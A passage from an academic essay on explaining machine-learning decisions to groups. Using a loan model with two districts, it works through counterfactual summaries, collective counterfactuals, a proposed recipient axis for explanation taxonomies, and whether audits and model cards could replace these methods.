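In the loan model, REPID could split the applicants by debt, which would separate the two kinds of ICE line and leave no variation within either part. This describes the model better than the average does, but it won't reveal the gap between North and South. REPID detects differences in how the model responds, and the model responds the same way to identical applications wherever they come from.

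Counterfactual summaries can address the gap more directly. In *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020), Kaivalya Rawal and Himabindu Lakkaraju proposed a method called AReS, which produces a short set of two-level rules. The outer level names a subgroup, and the inner level states which changes would reverse the model's decision for its members. The method looks for rules that are correct, cover many people, require inexpensive changes and are easy to read. Users can choose which subgroups to compare, so they could use it to check whether reversing a refusal is harder for some groups than for others. A summary for the two districts would contain these figures:

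| Change that would reverse the refusal | North (40 refused) | South (70 refused) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower debt only | 20 (50%) | 50 (71%) |
| Higher income only | 10 (25%) | 10 (14%) |
| Both | 10 (25%) | 10 (14%) |

A council in South would learn that debt is the main obstacle. However, a summary of counterfactuals can mislead unless it also gives the approval rates. Refused applicants need an average of 1.25 changes in North and 1.14 in South, which might suggest that the bank is easier on South. Averaged over all 100 applicants in each district, counting approved applicants as needing none, the figures are 0.5 in North and 0.8 in South.

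Collective counterfactuals search for changes for the whole group at once. Emilio Carrizosa, Jasone Ramírez-Ayerbe and Dolores Romero Morales proposed them in *Generating Collective Counterfactual Explanations in Score-Based Classification via Mathematical Optimization* (2024). Their method finds an altered input for each member of a group and minimises the total cost of the changes, subject to conditions that link the members. In a simplified form adapted to the loan model, the objective is

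min Σ d(xᵢ, cᵢ) + λ × m, subject to f(cᵢ) ≥ 50 for at least K applicants

where *xᵢ* is the application of refused applicant *i*, *cᵢ* is the altered version, *d* is the cost of altering it, and *m* is the number of different features changed anywhere in the group. The weight λ determines how strongly the method prefers a solution that changes the same few features for everybody. An applicant whom the solution doesn't help keeps her original application at no cost.

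Suppose the council in South wants 50 of the 70 refused applicants to qualify, and each change has a cost of 1. Lowering debt for all 50 applicants with high income and high debt has a total cost of 50 + λ. Lowering debt for only 40 of them and raising income for the ten applicants with low debt also takes 50 changes, but the total cost is 50 + 2λ because two features are involved. The method therefore recommends lowering debt, which the council could turn into one programme. Getting all 70 approved would take 80 changes across both features.

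Applicants with a low income and low debt get nothing from the debt programme, and neither do those who would need both changes. The optimisation gains efficiency by favouring the people who are easiest to help, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

Planning for the group can also show when individual counterfactuals conflict. Suppose the bank has money for only ten more loans in South. It can truthfully tell each of the 50 applicants with a high income and high debt that she would have been approved with low debt, but if all 50 pay off their debts, 40 will still be refused. Ahmad-Reza Ehyaei, Ali Shirali and Samira Samadi addressed a related problem in *Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport* (2024), which takes into account how many people are already in the position that others are advised to move to.

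Carrizosa and colleagues show that existing software can solve their problem for some kinds of model and datasets of moderate size. It would still require studies with people to find out whether a council would understand the result or choose a better policy because of it.

### What a recipient axis would add

Stage, access and scope don't distinguish an explanation for one applicant from one that a council can use. Existing lists of stakeholders mostly sort recipients by role, such as developer or regulator. A recipient axis would instead record whether one person, a group, an organisation or the public has to use the explanation:

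| Recipient | Example of an explanation | Information needed besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| One person | A counterfactual for one refusal | Her application |
| A group deciding together | Question sheets that members can divide and discuss | The system's purpose, rules and context |
| An organisation | A history of how staff handled the model's advice | Records of their decisions and reasons |
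| The public | Approval rates and collective counterfactuals by district | Data on all applicants, including approved ones |

Whether an explanation is for one person or a group is separate from its scope. A single developer might want a global explanation, while a medical team might discuss a local explanation of one scan. Classifying explanations by audience also draws attention to information that an explanation method can't get by querying the model.

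The recipient axis would be more informative if it recorded the recipients with whom researchers had tested a method. Anyone can read a SHAP chart, so the recipient is arguably not a property of the method, and inventors could claim that their method suits every recipient. Based on its original experiments, LIME would be classified only under "one person", because each participant judged its explanations alone, even when several of them contributed to the same classifier.

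A taxonomy would also have to state whose outcomes an explanation covers. Sokol and Flach's "cohort" comes closest, but it covers regions of the model's decision space as well as subgroups of the data. Applicants from North and South don't occupy separate regions, because people in both districts can submit identical applications. An entry such as "all applicants, compared by district" would be clearer than broadening the meaning of "local" or "global".

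### Whether statistics and documentation would be enough

Sceptics could argue that groups don't need new explanation methods because existing local explanations can be combined. This often works for counterfactuals. For example, counting the refused applicants in each district who needed only low debt to be approved would produce the summary above, if someone had all the letters.

It is riskier with feature scores. The following table averages the SHAP values of all applicants in each district, using the applicant with a low income and high debt as the reference:

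| | Income | Low debt | Average score above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 36 | 19 | 55 |
| South | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Difference | 6 | 9 | 15 |

Exactly 80% of applicants in each district have a high income, but a council might conclude from the averages that lower incomes in South account for 6 of the 15 points. The income column differs because a high income earns more points when debt is low, so South's debt also reduces the credit that SHAP gives to income. Every individual SHAP value is correct, but comparing the averages could lead the council to the wrong policy.

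A more convincing reply is that an audit would find the gap without any explanation method. Dividing approvals by applications gives approval rates of 60% and 30%, and a table of applicants by income and debt shows why they differ. Documentation can then make such figures public. Model cards, proposed by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues in 2019, are short documents that report a model's intended use and how well it performs for different groups of people.

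The sceptics are right that an audit detects a difference between groups more simply than a collective counterfactual does, and depends less on arbitrary settings such as λ. An audit is less suited to finding a remedy when a model has hundreds of inputs, because no readable table could list all their combinations. A collective counterfactual could then suggest which few changes would help the most people, although the council would still have to check whether those changes were feasible and fair.

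The Austrian study also partly supports the sceptics. Its 36 sheets were more like good documentation than the output of LIME or SHAP, and they gave people reasons to change their minds about a public system. But the job-seekers who gave up had the same sheets as everyone else. Schmude and colleagues recommend simpler language, a better balance of text and pictures, and involving affected people in the design. They also suggest assigning roles, such as supporters and opponents of a system, so that a group doesn't agree too quickly. These recommendations apply as much to audit reports as to model explanations, since a council can misread either.
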